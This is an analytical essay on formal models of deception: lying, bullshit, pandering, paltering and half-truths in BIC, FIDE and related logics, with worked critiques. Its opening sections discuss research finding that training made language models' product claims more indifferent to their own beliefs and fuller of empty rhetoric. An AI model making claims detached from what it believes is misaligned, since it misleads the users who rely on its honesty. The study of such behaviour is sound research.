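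Results for larger models are harder to interpret. Liang and colleagues report indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on a set of consumer-advice scenarios. Instructing the models to reason step by step, or to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, made no significant difference. They suggest that the scores were already too close to 1 to rise much. All the scenarios also contained unfavourable information that the model should have disclosed, so the models' beliefs may have varied too little to produce a correlation. The listed correlations also do not match the indices. The correlation for GPT-4o-mini is −0.48, which would give an index of 0.52. Every correlation in that set is ten times what the corresponding index implies, so a misplaced decimal point is likely.

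Liang and colleagues also had a language model look for kinds of bullshit such as empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words" and unverified claims. All of these became more common after training. People who judged a sample of the responses agreed little with one another, scoring 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model matched the majority's judgement 70% to 90% of the time, and always did so when at least 80% of the people agreed. Its judgements therefore seem reliable in clear cases, but many of the cases were unclear.

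### Are chatbots bullshitting?

When a chatbot states something false, people often say it is hallucinating. In 2023 Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu argued that it is bullshitting instead. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater developed this view in a 2024 paper, *ChatGPT is bullshit*. According to the summary on LLRX, a legal research site, they argue that language models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs, and that calling these bullshit helps people predict what the models will do. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They think the models clearly produce at least one of the two.

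The claim that AI produces soft bullshit is easier to defend, but it is weaker than the claim that AI bullshits in Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, bullshitters necessarily try to deceive people about what they are doing, so a machine without intentions could not be a bullshitter. Bergstrom and Ogbunu deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense, and define its bullshit by the intentions of its designers. Liang and colleagues instead attribute the bullshit to the model itself, treating the outcomes it prioritises as its effective intent and its internal representation of reality as its effective belief.

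BIC is little help to anyone who thinks that chatbots have no beliefs, because every agent in BIC believes at least the theorems. The closest BIC can get to such a chatbot is an agent with no beliefs about the outside world. Apart from theorems, everything this agent communicated about the world would be bullshit. But by axiom 5 and the bridge axioms, it would also believe that it was bullshitting, which a machine with no beliefs could not do.

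Cohen's account avoids the problem because it applies to texts regardless of who or what produced them. It would not cover most chatbot errors, though, because they are clear statements that are false, such as a wrong claim about a museum's opening hours. The account better fits the empty rhetoric that Liang and colleagues describe, such as a chatbot's sales pitch that a red car "combines style, charm, and adventure".

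The experiments complicate the claim that all language models are indifferent to truth. Before the extra training, Llama-3-8b's claims about a product depended quite strongly on what it had been told, and the training weakened that connection. Indifference in this sense is a matter of degree, and developers can increase or reduce it. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures do not measure how indifferent the chatbots of 2026 are.

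Hicks, Humphries and Slater could accept these findings and still call all the outputs bullshit. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but nobody would say the thermometer cares whether it is right. No correlation can establish regard for the truth if that requires caring about being right, but if it only requires that a speaker's claims depend on the speaker's beliefs, some language models have more of it than others.

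## Ulterior motives: separating ignorant speakers from deceptive ones

In BIC, the man fishing for a correction and the man showing off are both bullshitting. But the tourist has reason to treat them differently, since only the first would care to hear the real opening hours. FIDE separates the two men by their goals. Isaac and Bridewell argue that an ulterior motive distinguishes deceptive speakers from those who are merely ignorant or mistaken.

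### Seven explanations of one remark

Isaac and Bridewell's main example is a conversation at an office water cooler. Jones mentions that Smith is going to become a vice president. "That's what you get for kissing old man Bartleby's ass," Pratt replies. Jones believes *P*, "Smith's promotion is merit-based", and Pratt has in effect said not(*P*). Jones could explain the remark in seven ways:

- False belief: Pratt sincerely thinks that Smith did not earn the promotion, perhaps because he misinterpreted conversations between Smith and Bartleby.
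- Lying: Pratt knows that Smith earned it, but wants Jones to think otherwise.
- Ignorance: Pratt has no firm view and is ashamed of that, so he says something that will get Jones to reveal what he thinks.
- Bullshit: Pratt has no view and does not care. He wants to seem informed about office politics, or just enjoys arguing.
- Pandering: Pratt thinks Jones is jealous of Smith, and says what Jones would like to hear in order to rise in his estimation.
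- Paltering: Pratt knows that Smith earned the promotion, but also that Smith often flatters Bartleby. He mentions the flattery, which is real, so that Jones will draw the wrong conclusion.
- Misspeaking: Pratt believes that Smith earned it and has no reason to deny it. He may simply have confused Smith with someone else for a moment.

Jones's best response depends on the explanation for Pratt's claim. If Pratt is mistaken or ignorant, Jones can offer him evidence that Smith deserved the promotion. If Pratt is lying, Jones needs to find out why. If Pratt is bullshitting, evidence won't help, because he only wants to keep his own story consistent.

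Isaac and Bridewell classify the explanations by what Jones thinks Pratt believes, whether Jones thinks Pratt has an ulterior motive, and what Jones thinks Pratt thinks Jones believes. The first two are enough for six of the seven types.

| Pratt's belief, according to Jones | Ulterior motive | No ulterior motive |
|---|---|---|
| *P* (Smith earned it) | lying | misspeaking |
| ig(*P*) (no belief either way) | bullshit | ignorance |
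| not(*P*) (Smith did not earn it) | paltering | false belief |

Paltering fits its row only if *P* concerns the literal content of Pratt's remark, because Pratt believes that Smith flatters Bartleby but doesn't believe that flattery won the promotion.

The third factor matters only for pandering. The table's diagnoses hold if Pratt thinks Jones believes *P* or has no belief about it. If Pratt thinks Jones believes not(*P*), pandering becomes a second possibility in each row of the middle column, and the right-hand column stays the same.

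### Models inside models

FIDE represents the conversation from Jones's point of view. The outermost model is Jones's model of himself, which has one partition for beliefs and one for goals. When he starts talking to Pratt, he adds a model of Pratt, with the same two partitions, and links it to his own beliefs. If he thinks Pratt has beliefs or goals about somebody's mind, he links a third model to the relevant partition of the second, and he can nest models this way to any depth. For example, (B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones not(*P*)))) means that Jones believes Pratt has the goal that Jones believe not(*P*).

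The rule that Pratt's model inherits Jones's beliefs by default comes from ViewGen, a dialogue program that Ballim and Wilks described in 1991. Lee and Wilks explain in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts* that most beliefs are common ones, such as that the world is round, so a program can ascribe its own beliefs to other people until it has evidence against doing so. It cannot do the same with goals, because people drop a goal once they achieve it, and many goals belong to particular roles. ViewGen therefore assigns goals partly by stereotype, giving a doctor, for example, the goals of diagnosing diseases and curing patients.

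ViewGen adds a level of nesting only when a conversation requires one, whereas BIC's possible-worlds semantics starts from all the possibilities. In *Recognizing Deception*, which describes a forerunner of FIDE, Bridewell and Isaac (2011) rejected possible worlds as impractical for a program that must keep up with a live conversation.

### The norm of truthfulness

In FIDE, some goals, which Isaac and Bridewell call ethical goals, apply to every agent by default, though an agent's ordinary goals can override them. The one that matters for conversation is T, which allows an agent to say that *P* only if the agent believes *P*. T is their version of Grice's rule against saying what one believes false, but it is stricter because it also forbids statements that the agent neither believes nor disbelieves.

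When an agent ranks an ordinary goal *X* above T, *X* defeats T, and FIDE adds a further goal to the agent's model:

(G Agt defeat(X, T))

*X* is then an ulterior motive, and the agent is prepared to violate T whenever doing so serves *X*. The motive is "ulterior" because it lies outside the norms of conversation. It need not be secret, and the agent need not say anything untrue. For example, a patient who asks a doctor for the painkiller Vicodin so that he can sell it may really be in severe pain. Isaac and Bridewell count his plan to sell it as an ulterior motive whether or not he violates T.

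One ulterior motive can serve another. Pratt may want Jones to think the promotion undeserved because that would start a rivalry between Jones and Smith, which would help Pratt get promoted. Each of these goals counts as an ulterior motive if Pratt ranks it above T.

### False belief and lying in FIDE

Two formulas represent Jones's view that Pratt is honestly mistaken:

(B Jones P)

(B Jones (B Pratt not(P)))

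The second stops Pratt's model from inheriting *P*. If Jones instead thinks that Pratt is lying, the formulas are:

(B Jones P)

(B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones not(P))))

Here nothing blocks the inheritance, so Jones's belief that Pratt believes *P* needs no separate formula. Pratt's goal that Jones believe not(*P*) is the ulterior motive *X*. It gives Pratt a reason to say things he does not believe, so Isaac and Bridewell derive (G Pratt defeat(X, T)). They point out that this holds whether or not he says any of them. The formulas describe only a state of mind and contain nothing like BIC's communication operator.

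These formulas describe a liar who wants the hearer to believe the lie. Isaac and Bridewell know that philosophers dispute this condition, and they omit it from their general definition of lying. Under that definition, a speaker lies when they contradict their own beliefs and have an ulterior motive. Unlike BIC, FIDE counts the student who denies cheating as a liar, because he ranks avoiding punishment above T.

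But the general definition also seems to cover Mark Antony's irony about Brutus, since he ranks turning the crowd against Brutus above T. *Eliminating deceptions and mistaken belief to infer conversational implicature*, a paper on ViewGen, has a test that would exempt him. If *Q* is what the speaker said, the hearer can rule out deception and honest error when the following is true:

(B hearer (B speaker (B hearer (B speaker not(Q)))))

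That is, the hearer thinks the speaker expects the hearer to know already that the speaker believes *Q* is false. A speaker who expects this cannot be hoping to deceive anyone about *Q*. However, the student knows that the dean knows he is guilty, and if the dean realises this, the student passes the test just as Antony does. A version of FIDE that used the test to exempt irony would also exempt bald-faced lies.

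### Why pandering needs four levels

The classification by beliefs treats pandering as a matter of three levels: Jones believes that Pratt believes that Jones believes not(*P*). Isaac and Bridewell also give what they call a more subtle analysis. People who pander say what they think the hearer wants to hear, and "wants to hear" plausibly means "wants the speaker to believe". This requires four levels:

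(B Jones (B Pratt (G Jones (B Pratt not(P)))))

Jones believes that Pratt believes that Jones wants Pratt to believe not(*P*). The first two levels are needed because this is Jones's view of what Pratt thinks. The third is a goal that Pratt attributes to Jones, and the fourth is the belief that Jones supposedly wants Pratt to hold.

The extra level matters when people want to hear something they do not believe themselves. A host may think his soup is too salty but still want his guests to think it is delicious. A guest who sees this and praises the soup to win his favour is pandering. The three-level analysis does not count her as pandering, because she does not think the host believes the soup is delicious. Isaac and Bridewell's example is a politician who tells a fundraising rally in Detroit that Michigan has beautiful trees. He is pandering if he says this because he believes the audience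 wants him to think the trees are beautiful, regardless of what he or the audience actually thinks of them.

The formula omits the word "because" and records only what Pratt thinks Jones wants. Isaac and Bridewell suggest that a program could infer an ulterior motive whenever it finds this pattern of belief, belief, goal and belief. Such a program would often be wrong. For example, a guest who loves the soup and knows that the host hopes she does fits the pattern even when she praises it sincerely.

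Philosophers have long known that someone can invent a conversation that requires any given number of levels of nested belief, but real conversations seem to need few. Lee studied collections of recorded dialogues and found no dialogue that required more than two levels. Other researchers reported similar results for the Map Task recordings, in which one person guides another along a route on a map. But people finding a route together have little reason to flatter each other, so these results do not show that pandering is rare or that two levels would be enough to recognise it.

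### A headache in the emergency department

In the ViewGen paper on deception, David says "Mark isn't here" when the program believes that Mark is there. If the program already believes that David knows Mark is there, it concludes that David is trying to deceive it. If it already believes that David thinks Mark is absent, it concludes that he is mistaken. Usually a hearer has no earlier belief about what the speaker thinks, and then the program cannot tell whether the speaker is deceptive or mistaken. The paper acknowledges that its definition of deception is too strict for most situations.

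Bridewell and Isaac's 2011 model uses the speaker's possible motives as further evidence. In their example, a patient in an emergency department says he has a terrible headache. When the physician asks about Tylenol, the patient says he is allergic to it and adds that Vicodin really helped last time. Vicodin contains a narcotic and acetaminophen, the active ingredient of Tylenol, so someone allergic to Tylenol should also be allergic to Vicodin.

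Bridewell and Isaac describe three physicians. The first is naive and adds everything the patient says to her own beliefs. She intends to give him Vicodin, then infers that he is allergic to it, which contradicts her belief that it works for him. She may prescribe something else to be safe, but she cannot represent a lie because she has no model of the patient's mind.

The second physician is sceptical from the start, perhaps because a nurse has warned her that the patient is an addict. She stores his statements as things he wants her to believe. In the notation of FIDE, his claim to have a headache becomes:

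(B physician (G patient (B physician (has-headache patient))))

The third physician reasons at first like the first physician, then like the second. She looks for an explanation of the contradiction and finds that the patient could be requesting Vicodin for either of two unrelated goals, to relieve pain or to become intoxicated. She therefore moves his claims from her own beliefs to her model of what he wants her to believe. She infers that he wants to become intoxicated and decides to recommend a rehabilitation clinic.

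In a variant of the example, the patient says he is allergic to Advil but that Motrin helped. Both drugs contain ibuprofen, so his claims conflict in the same way. But neither drug is intoxicating, so the physician has no ulterior motive to infer and can conclude that the patient is confused rather than deceptive. The two cases differ only in whether the patient has an apparent motive to deceive.

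The inference is reasonable but risky. Bridewell and Isaac recognise that a possible motive is not enough to accuse someone, so their physician also waits for a contradiction. Yet an honest patient who is wrong about his Tylenol allergy, and remembers only that Vicodin worked, would supply both a possible motive and a contradiction. A physician can use the model to represent her suspicion, but not to measure how strong the evidence for it is.

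### What goals add to beliefs

In the water cooler example, Pratt has the same beliefs about Smith's promotion whether he is ignorant or bullshitting, and Jones represents both cases with (B Jones (B Pratt ig(*P*))). Unlike BIC, FIDE adds a goal, (G Pratt defeat(X, T)), for the bullshitter only. This allows Jones to educate the ignorant Pratt and ignore the bullshitting one.

The distinction is useful, but it does not follow from the definition of T. Suppose that Pratt is fishing for information.

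1. T permits him to say not(*P*) only if not(*P*) is among his beliefs.
2. He has no belief either way, so he violates T when he says it.
3. He does this deliberately, to find out what Jones thinks and to hide his own ignorance. He therefore ranks at least one of these goals above T.
4. By definition, a goal that he ranks above T is an ulterior motive.

By this reasoning, the ignorant Pratt is a bullshitter. Isaac and Bridewell say that he has no ulterior motive because he cares about the truth, but a speaker can care about the truth without obeying T, as the man who is fishing does.

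In a similar case from the 2011 paper, a physician asks a patient whether he is allergic to ibuprofen. The patient does not know what ibuprofen is, but he says yes because that is the cautious answer and he does not want to seem ignorant. Bridewell and Isaac class him as ignorant, since he may still value the truth. His wish not to seem ignorant is almost the same as the wish to seem informed, which they give as a typical motive for bullshit at the water cooler.

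One could repair the account by replacing T with a broader norm, such as helping the conversation arrive at the truth. The man fishing for a correction follows this norm, but the man showing off does not. Isaac and Bridewell come close to this repair when they explain that a liar's goal is ulterior because it conflicts with the assumed purpose of conversation, conveying the truth. The patient would remain a borderline case, because his answer keeps him safe but tells the physician something he does not know.

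### Polite lies

*Reasoning About Deceit*, a later two-part essay by Bridewell and Isaac, treats truthfulness as one of several standing norms, along with being polite, brief and relevant. Speakers rank these norms and try to satisfy as many as they can. Deception proper occurs when some other goal outranks these norms, as when a car salesman cares more about selling the car than about being truthful.

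In their example of a conflict between norms, a man called Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer. Alistair says, "Yeah, man, you're the best!" Will then auditions for *American Idol*, and the judges laugh until they cry. If Alistair has good taste in music, Will can conclude that his friend told a polite lie.

This lie is hard to classify. If politeness is a standing norm, it is not an ulterior motive. Alistair then said something he believed was false without an ulterior motive, which is misspeaking according to the table above, even though he chose his words on purpose. If politeness is instead an ordinary goal, Alistair lied, but then every insincere compliment involves an ulterior motive.

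Isaac seems willing to accept the second result. He told Gizmodo in 2017 that "deception" is a loaded word that people usually reserve for acts they disapprove of. In his view, an ulterior motive need not be bad. Someone who feigns interest in a colleague's favourite sports team may be "technically" deceptive, but is doing something friendly and harmless.

### A truthful witness with an ulterior motive

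A speaker who misleads nobody is a harder test of the claim that an ulterior motive marks deception. Suppose the police offer a reward for a burglar's name, and a witness would name anyone to get it. He happened to see the burglar. He gives the right name, and the detective believes him.

In BIC, this is intentional sincere communication. In FIDE, the witness has an ulterior motive because he ranks the reward above T, even though he did not have to violate T. Since he believes what he says, his statement counts as paltering, a form of deception. Yet the detective has learned the truth, and the witness doesn't need anyone to be wrong to get what he wants. An ulterior motive need not be secret, so he would still have one if he had told the detective that he would say anything for the money.

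This speaker is unreliable rather than deceptive. He would have named somebody even if he had seen nothing, so the detective should not rely on his word alone, and that is a good reason to want FIDE to pick him out. But the formula (G Agt defeat(X, T)) describes what a speaker is prepared to do, and whether he deceives depends on what he does or tries to do. The patient who is in real pain but plans to sell his Vicodin is a more convincing case of truthful deception, because his plan requires the physician to believe something false about what he will do with the pills.

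*Reasoning About Deceit* has a narrower criterion, which counts a statement as deceptive if an ulterior motive played a role in producing it. A witness who named the burglar before he heard about the reward would not count as deceptive, even if he would have lied to get it, but one who came forward for the money would. To exclude the second witness too, one could require that the motive depend on the hearer having a false belief. In the Gizmodo interview, Isaac describes deception as an act intended to misdirect or to induce a false belief, and this witness intends neither. But the added requirement would restore the intention to deceive, which Isaac and Bridewell introduced ulterior motives to avoid.

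### Finding the motive

FIDE represents what Jones believes at a single moment. Isaac and Bridewell give no rules for inferring a diagnosis from Pratt's remark. They say such rules are outside the scope of their paper, but offer advice for anyone who wants to write them.

The main suggestion is to ask whether the speaker has an ulterior motive and what the speaker believes. Answering one question narrows what is left to find out. If Jones knows that Pratt wants to cause conflict in the office, he already knows that Pratt is being deceptive and only needs to work out what Pratt believes about the promotion. If Jones instead knows that Pratt was away last month and has no inside information, he only needs to ask whether Pratt has a motive.

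The setting can simplify the problem further. In many conversations, a hearer can safely disregard misspeaking, ignorance and paltering. This leaves one possibility in each row of the table, so the hearer can tell from the speaker's belief whether there is an ulterior motive. If there is, the hearer still has to choose between lying and bullshit. In conversation at a water cooler, either is likely, but Isaac and Bridewell think bullshit is an unlikely explanation of testimony in court.

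They also advise hearers to stop investigating once they know enough to act. If Pratt is Jones's equal, Jones can ignore him as soon as he detects an ulterior motive. If Pratt is Jones's boss, a lie may hint at how Pratt expects Jones to behave, so Jones needs to know whether Pratt lied. An emergency physician may only need to know whether a patient is lying about his headache. A family doctor should also find out why he is lying, because the patient needs treatment if he is an addict but not if he is a dealer.

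Bullshit remains the hardest type to detect. Lying and pandering each have a typical pattern of beliefs and goals about the other person's mind, but bullshit, as Isaac and Bridewell concede, has none. Jones can record only ig(*P*) and the existence of some goal that defeats T. The bullshitter might want to impress, to pass the time or to win an argument, and the structure of the models doesn't favour any of these goals over the others.

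Evidence may not settle a disagreement even when the speaker has no ulterior motive. In the second part of *Reasoning About Deceit*, Andre insists to his sibling Iman that the media chose biased pictures of the crowd at a presidential inauguration. Iman cites attendance figures, and Andre replies, "Those are your facts, not mine." Bridewell and Isaac suggest that he may be following norms such as preserving his firmest beliefs or staying loyal to his political group. Neither lying nor simple false belief describes him well, and the advice to educate a mistaken speaker would not help Iman much.

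### Motives hidden from the speaker

Isaac and Bridewell cannot yet fully characterise the deception in Munchausen by proxy, in which a caretaker invents or causes illness in someone in their care, usually a child, and seeks medical treatment for it. In the 2011 paper's version, a mother tells a physician that her daughter has constant headaches and sinus trouble, and has already seen three doctors and had two operations. The physician examines the girl and finds nothing wrong, but the mother asks for an X-ray.

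As in the Vicodin case, the physician removes the mother's claims from her own beliefs. In that case a motive helped her infer deception, but here she cannot find one. Bridewell and Isaac represent the missing motive with two question marks among the mother's goals. The physician can still infer that the mother wants unnecessary tests, diagnose Munchausen by proxy from that, and only then conclude that the mother has been deceiving her.

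The difficulty for FIDE, according to Isaac and Bridewell, is that people with the condition do not know their own motive. A motive that the hearer cannot identify is not a special problem, since the same is true of most bullshit. *Recognizing Deception* assumes that agents have beliefs about their own goals, so it cannot represent a goal that someone does not recognise in herself. BIC's bridge axioms also rule out hidden intentions.

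The problem may be smaller than it looks. *Proposed Framework for the Psychological Treatment of Munchausen by Proxy Survivors* describes perpetrators as consciously aware of their manipulations, though compulsively driven by needs for attention, control and a sense of importance. If so, the mother knows that her daughter is well and that she wants the physician to believe otherwise. That is an ordinary lie, which FIDE can represent with the same formulas as Pratt's:

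(B physician (healthy daughter))

(B physician (G mother (B physician not(healthy daughter))))

The formulas leave out only the need that the lie serves, which the mother may not understand herself.

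## Half-truths and silence: misleading without saying anything false

The tout can sell his Monday tickets without saying anything he believes is false. When the tourist says she has Monday free, he can reply, "The museum opens at ten, and it's quietest early in the week." Both statements may be true, since the museum opens at ten on the days it opens, and Tuesday is early in the week. He could also say nothing about the hours and hold out a ticket. Either way, she will probably come to believe that the museum is open on Mondays.

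### What is said and what is implied

Grice called something that a speaker gets across without saying it a conversational implicature. In one of his examples, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The driver can reason as follows:

1. He said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. That would not help me if the garage were closed or had no petrol.
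3. I have no reason to think that he isn't trying to help.
4. So he thinks that the garage is open and has petrol.

If the passer-by knows that the garage is closed, he has misled the driver with a true statement. An implicature, unlike a logical consequence, can disappear when the speaker says more. The passer-by could have added "but it's closed today" without contradicting himself.

Philosophers call such misleading truths palters, false implicatures or attempts to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Coleman and Kay, in which a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Similarly, an academic may book a restaurant table as "Dr.", hoping the staff will take him for a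 physician. Bill Clinton said "There is no improper relationship", in the present tense, intending people to believe that there had never been one.

### Lying versus misleading

None of these people lies by the traditional definition, because they all believe what they say. Some philosophers think this definition is too narrow. Sissela Bok defines a lie as any intentionally deceptive message that is stated, and Jörg Meibauer counts a truthful statement as a lie if the speaker uses it to imply something he believes is false.

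American perjury law follows the traditional definition. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston answered that his company had held one for about six months. This was true, but he had also held a personal account. In 1973 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction for perjury, ruling that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

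Jennifer Saul also thinks that liars must say something they believe is false, but she denies that misleading is generally any better. In one of her examples, a man who wants to kill his guest cooks her dinner in peanut oil, knowing that she has a deadly peanut allergy. She asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, and he truthfully says that he didn't. Lying would not seem to have made him any worse. Jonathan Adler considers the argument that misleading is less bad than lying, as is commonly thought, because hearers are responsible for the inferences they draw. But he also points out that the speaker directly intends the false conclusion. The peanut case suggests that any responsibility the hearer has does little to reduce the speaker's.

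Even if lying requires saying something, it is not always clear what someone has said. Andreas Stokke argues that what a speaker says depends on the question under discussion. If the tourist had asked when the museum opens on Mondays and the tout had answered "It opens at ten," he would have said that it opens at ten on Mondays, and he would have lied. If she had asked about its usual hours, the same answer would have been true and at most misleading.

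Emanuel Viebahn instead distinguishes lying from misleading by what speakers commit themselves to. On his account, liars commit themselves to something they believe is false and so take on responsibility for defending it, while people who merely mislead avoid this responsibility. When the driver comes back to complain, the passer-by can answer that he never said the garage was open. The two accounts differ on a gardener who has had a terrible crop and says, "We've got tomatoes coming out of our ears." Saul's definition excludes metaphors, so it does not count this as a lie, but Viebahn's can, because the gardener has committed himself to having plenty of tomatoes.

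### Paltering in negotiations

Suppose a woman is selling a company whose sales have grown for ten years, but she expects no growth next year. If she tells the buyer that sales will keep growing, psychologists call this a lie of commission. If he says he assumes they will and she keeps quiet, they call it a lie of omission, although silence is not a lie by the traditional definition. If she instead replies that sales have grown every year for a decade, she is paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) treats paltering as a separate form of deception because it is active, unlike omission, and truthful, unlike a lie.

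"Artful Paltering" reports two pilot studies and six experiments on paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. According to Time, more than 1,750 people took part. More than half of 184 business executives admitted to paltering, and most of these said they did it to get a better deal. In the experiments, palterers tended to get better terms than honest negotiators, but they risked getting no deal and a worse reputation. Palterers emphasised that their statements were true, and Todd Rogers, one of the researchers, said of his own paltering that "it doesn't feel as unethical as lying". The people who were misled emphasised the false impression, and judged paltering more harshly when it came in answer to a direct question.

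One of the researchers, Francesca Gino, lost her tenure at Harvard in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. In the Many Co-Authors project, her collaborators report who collected the data for their joint papers, and *Living #49* is the entry for this one. The project covers her joint papers in general, so the entry is not evidence against this paper, but a replication by another group would make the results more secure.

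Other experimenters found that people's choice between misleading someone with the truth and telling them very little depended on how suspicious the hearer was likely to be and how much of the truth the speaker would have to reveal. Benjamin Weissman and Marina Terkourafi found in 2019 that people do not consider most kinds of false implicature to be lies. In 2021 Louisa Reins and Alex Wiegmann found that people do call some indirect deceptions lies, and are more willing to do so when they think the speaker is committed to the false claim. This second result fits Viebahn's account better than a rule that lying depends strictly on what someone said.

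### The half-truth formula

Sakama and colleagues define half-truths using the example of John, who wants to marry his girlfriend Mary. He tells her that he has got a permanent position at a company, expecting her to conclude that he will have a stable income. But the company is almost bankrupt, and he does not tell her this. Let *a* be John, *b* be Mary, *p* be "John has a permanent position" and *d* be "John will have a stable income". John tells a half-truth about *p* in order to get Mary to believe *d*:

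HT_ab(p, d) = I-SINC_ab(p) ∧ ¬B_a B_b d ∧ B_a B_b(p → d) ∧ B_a ¬d ∧ ¬C_ab ¬d ∧ I_a B_b d

- I-SINC_ab(*p*): John tells Mary that he has a permanent position, believes it, and intends her to believe it.
- ¬B_a B_b *d*: he does not believe that she already thinks his income will be stable.
- B_a B_b(*p* → *d*): he believes that she believes that if he has a permanent position, he will have a stable income.
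- B_a ¬*d*: he believes that his income will not be stable.
- ¬C_ab ¬*d*: he does not tell her so.
- I_a B_b *d*: he intends her to believe that it will be stable.

John also wants Mary to decide to marry him. Sakama and colleagues represent this aim as the objective *e* of a half-truth. Including an objective adds three conditions to HT_ab(*p*, *d*): John intends Mary to believe *e*, he does not believe that she already does, and he believes that she accepts *d* → *e*. Unlike *d*, *e* need not be something he thinks is false.

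The formula leaves open whether John is lying about his income. He believes *d* is false and intends Mary to believe it, so he meets all three conditions for a lie if he also communicates it. Since communication in BIC can be any way of informing someone, one could argue that John informs Mary of his stable income by implying it. In that case his half-truth about *p* is also a lie about *d*, as Meibauer would say. But Sakama and colleagues mention implicit communication only of a statement's logical consequences, and *d* does not follow from *p*. In BIC, the dispute over lying and misleading is therefore about how much the operator C_ab covers.

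The formula also implies that John thinks Mary is already mistaken. He believes *p* and ¬*d*, so he believes that *p* → *d* is false, yet he believes that she accepts it. His half-truth works by giving her a true premise to combine with a false one. This is a strange description of Mary. She probably just thinks, correctly, that permanent jobs usually come with a stable income.

### Tautologies and old news

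Sakama and colleagues' definition of a half-truth rules out half-truths about tautologies, which are sentences that are true in every possible world. Yet they state that someone can consistently tell one, and they list this as a feature that distinguishes half-truths from lies, bullshit and withheld information. To see the conflict, let ⊤ be any tautology, and suppose that HT_ab(⊤, *d*) holds.

1. By the definition, B_a B_b(⊤ → *d*).
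2. Since ⊤ is always true, ⊤ → *d* is equivalent to *d*. So B_a B_b *d*.
3. The definition also includes ¬B_a B_b *d*, which is a contradiction.

People can mislead with tautologies. Suppose money is missing from a shop, and the owner asks the manager whether the cashier took it. The manager knows the cashier is innocent, but shrugs and says, "Either he did or he didn't," hoping the owner will think he suspects the cashier. The owner would draw that conclusion from how uninformative his answer was, not from its content.

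The definition also excludes half-truths that the speaker believes the hearer already knows. If John believed that Mary already knew about his permanent position, then by B_a B_b(*p* → *d*) he would also believe that she already expected him to have a stable income, which the definition rules out. But people often mislead each other by mentioning facts that both of them know. Isaac and Bridewell describe a car dealer who praises a car's wheels to distract a buyer from a problem with the engine. The buyer may already have noticed that the wheels are good, but the dealer misleads her by choosing to talk about them.

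Replacing *p* → *d* in the definition with C_ab *p* → *d* would handle the case of old news, because the buyer could then draw her conclusion from the dealer's remark. It would not handle the case of the manager's tautology, because in BIC everyone is always communicating every tautology to everyone else.

### Telling Mary about the bankruptcy

Now suppose that John also tells Mary that the company is almost bankrupt (*q*). Sakama and colleagues claim that adding a sincere statement to a half-truth need not produce another half-truth, because the combined statement might not lead the hearer to the same conclusion. That is how people reason, but it is not how the formula works. If John tells a half-truth about *p* and communicates *q* with intentional sincerity, he also tells a half-truth about *p* ∧ *q*:

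1. Intentional sincere statements combine, so I-SINC_ab(*p* ∧ *q*).
2. If *p* alone is enough for *d*, then *p* together with anything else is also enough. Formally, *p* → *d* implies (*p* ∧ *q*) → *d*, so B_a B_b((*p* ∧ *q*) → *d*).
3. The remaining conditions concern only *d*, and they have not changed.

The same proof shows that two half-truths with the same conclusion combine into a third half-truth, though Sakama and colleagues deny this too. Their claim is correct only for a plain sincere statement, which John might make without intending Mary to believe it.

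The trouble comes from →, the material conditional of classical logic, which is false only when *p* is true and *d* is false. Extra information can never defeat it. It doesn't help to suppose that John will stop thinking Mary accepts *p* → *d* once she hears about the bankruptcy, because then he would not be telling a half-truth about *p* either, even though mentioning only the permanent position is as misleading as ever.

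In their 2010 paper, Sakama and colleagues had used a more cautious conditional. As Heidenreich reports, they called the result deception, and Chiaki Sakama relabelled it as a half-truth two years later:

C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p ∧ B_a B_b(p ∧ ¬B_b ¬d → d) ∧ B_a ¬B_b ¬d ∧ B_a ¬d ∧ I_a B_b d

Here Mary's rule is a default. She concludes from the permanent position that John's income will be stable, unless she believes that it won't be. She can therefore believe both *p* and ¬*d* without contradiction, which she cannot do if she accepts *p* → *d*. The default also gives the right answer if John expects the bankruptcy to convince her that his income will be unstable. He then no longer believes ¬B_b ¬*d*, so he is not telling a half-truth.

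But the default makes no difference as long as the definition applies:

1. By the definition, John believes that Mary does not believe ¬*d*.
2. By axiom 5, if she does not believe ¬*d*, she believes that she does not. So B_a B_b ¬B_b ¬*d*.
3. Together with her default rule, this gives B_a B_b(*p* → *d*).

So John still has to believe that Mary accepts the ordinary conditional, and the proof about adding *q* works as before. If the bankruptcy only made her unsure about his income, she would still conclude from her rule that his income was stable. The older definition avoids the contradiction over tautologies only because it lacks the condition ¬B_a B_b *d*.

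The definition needs nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. Caminada, one of the creators of BIC, had already argued for this in *Truth, Lies and BS*. His example is a man who wants a friend to visit for the weekend and truthfully tells him that the newspaper predicts good weather. The man does not mention that the paper's forecasts are notoriously unreliable, or that the much better television forecast predicts rain. Caminada argues that leaving out information in classical logic can only cause the hearer to miss conclusions, whereas in nonmonotonic logic it can cause him to draw wrong ones. This is slightly too strong, because a hearer who wrongly accepts *p* → *d* will also reach a wrong conclusion in classical logic. But only nonmonotonic logic explains how a half-truth can mislead someone whose beliefs were all true beforehand.

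Ismail and Attia, in *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion*, call an event misleading when a source conveys *P*, *P* and the common ground together defeasibly imply *Q*, and either *Q* is false or the source does not believe it. "Defeasibly" means that further information can cancel the implication. For example, John's permanent position can imply a stable income, but his permanent position at a nearly bankrupt company does not. Repairing the BIC formula in the same way would also require applying it to the whole of what John says, because in BIC anyone who communicates *p* ∧ *q* also communicates *p*, and *p* alone would still imply *d*.

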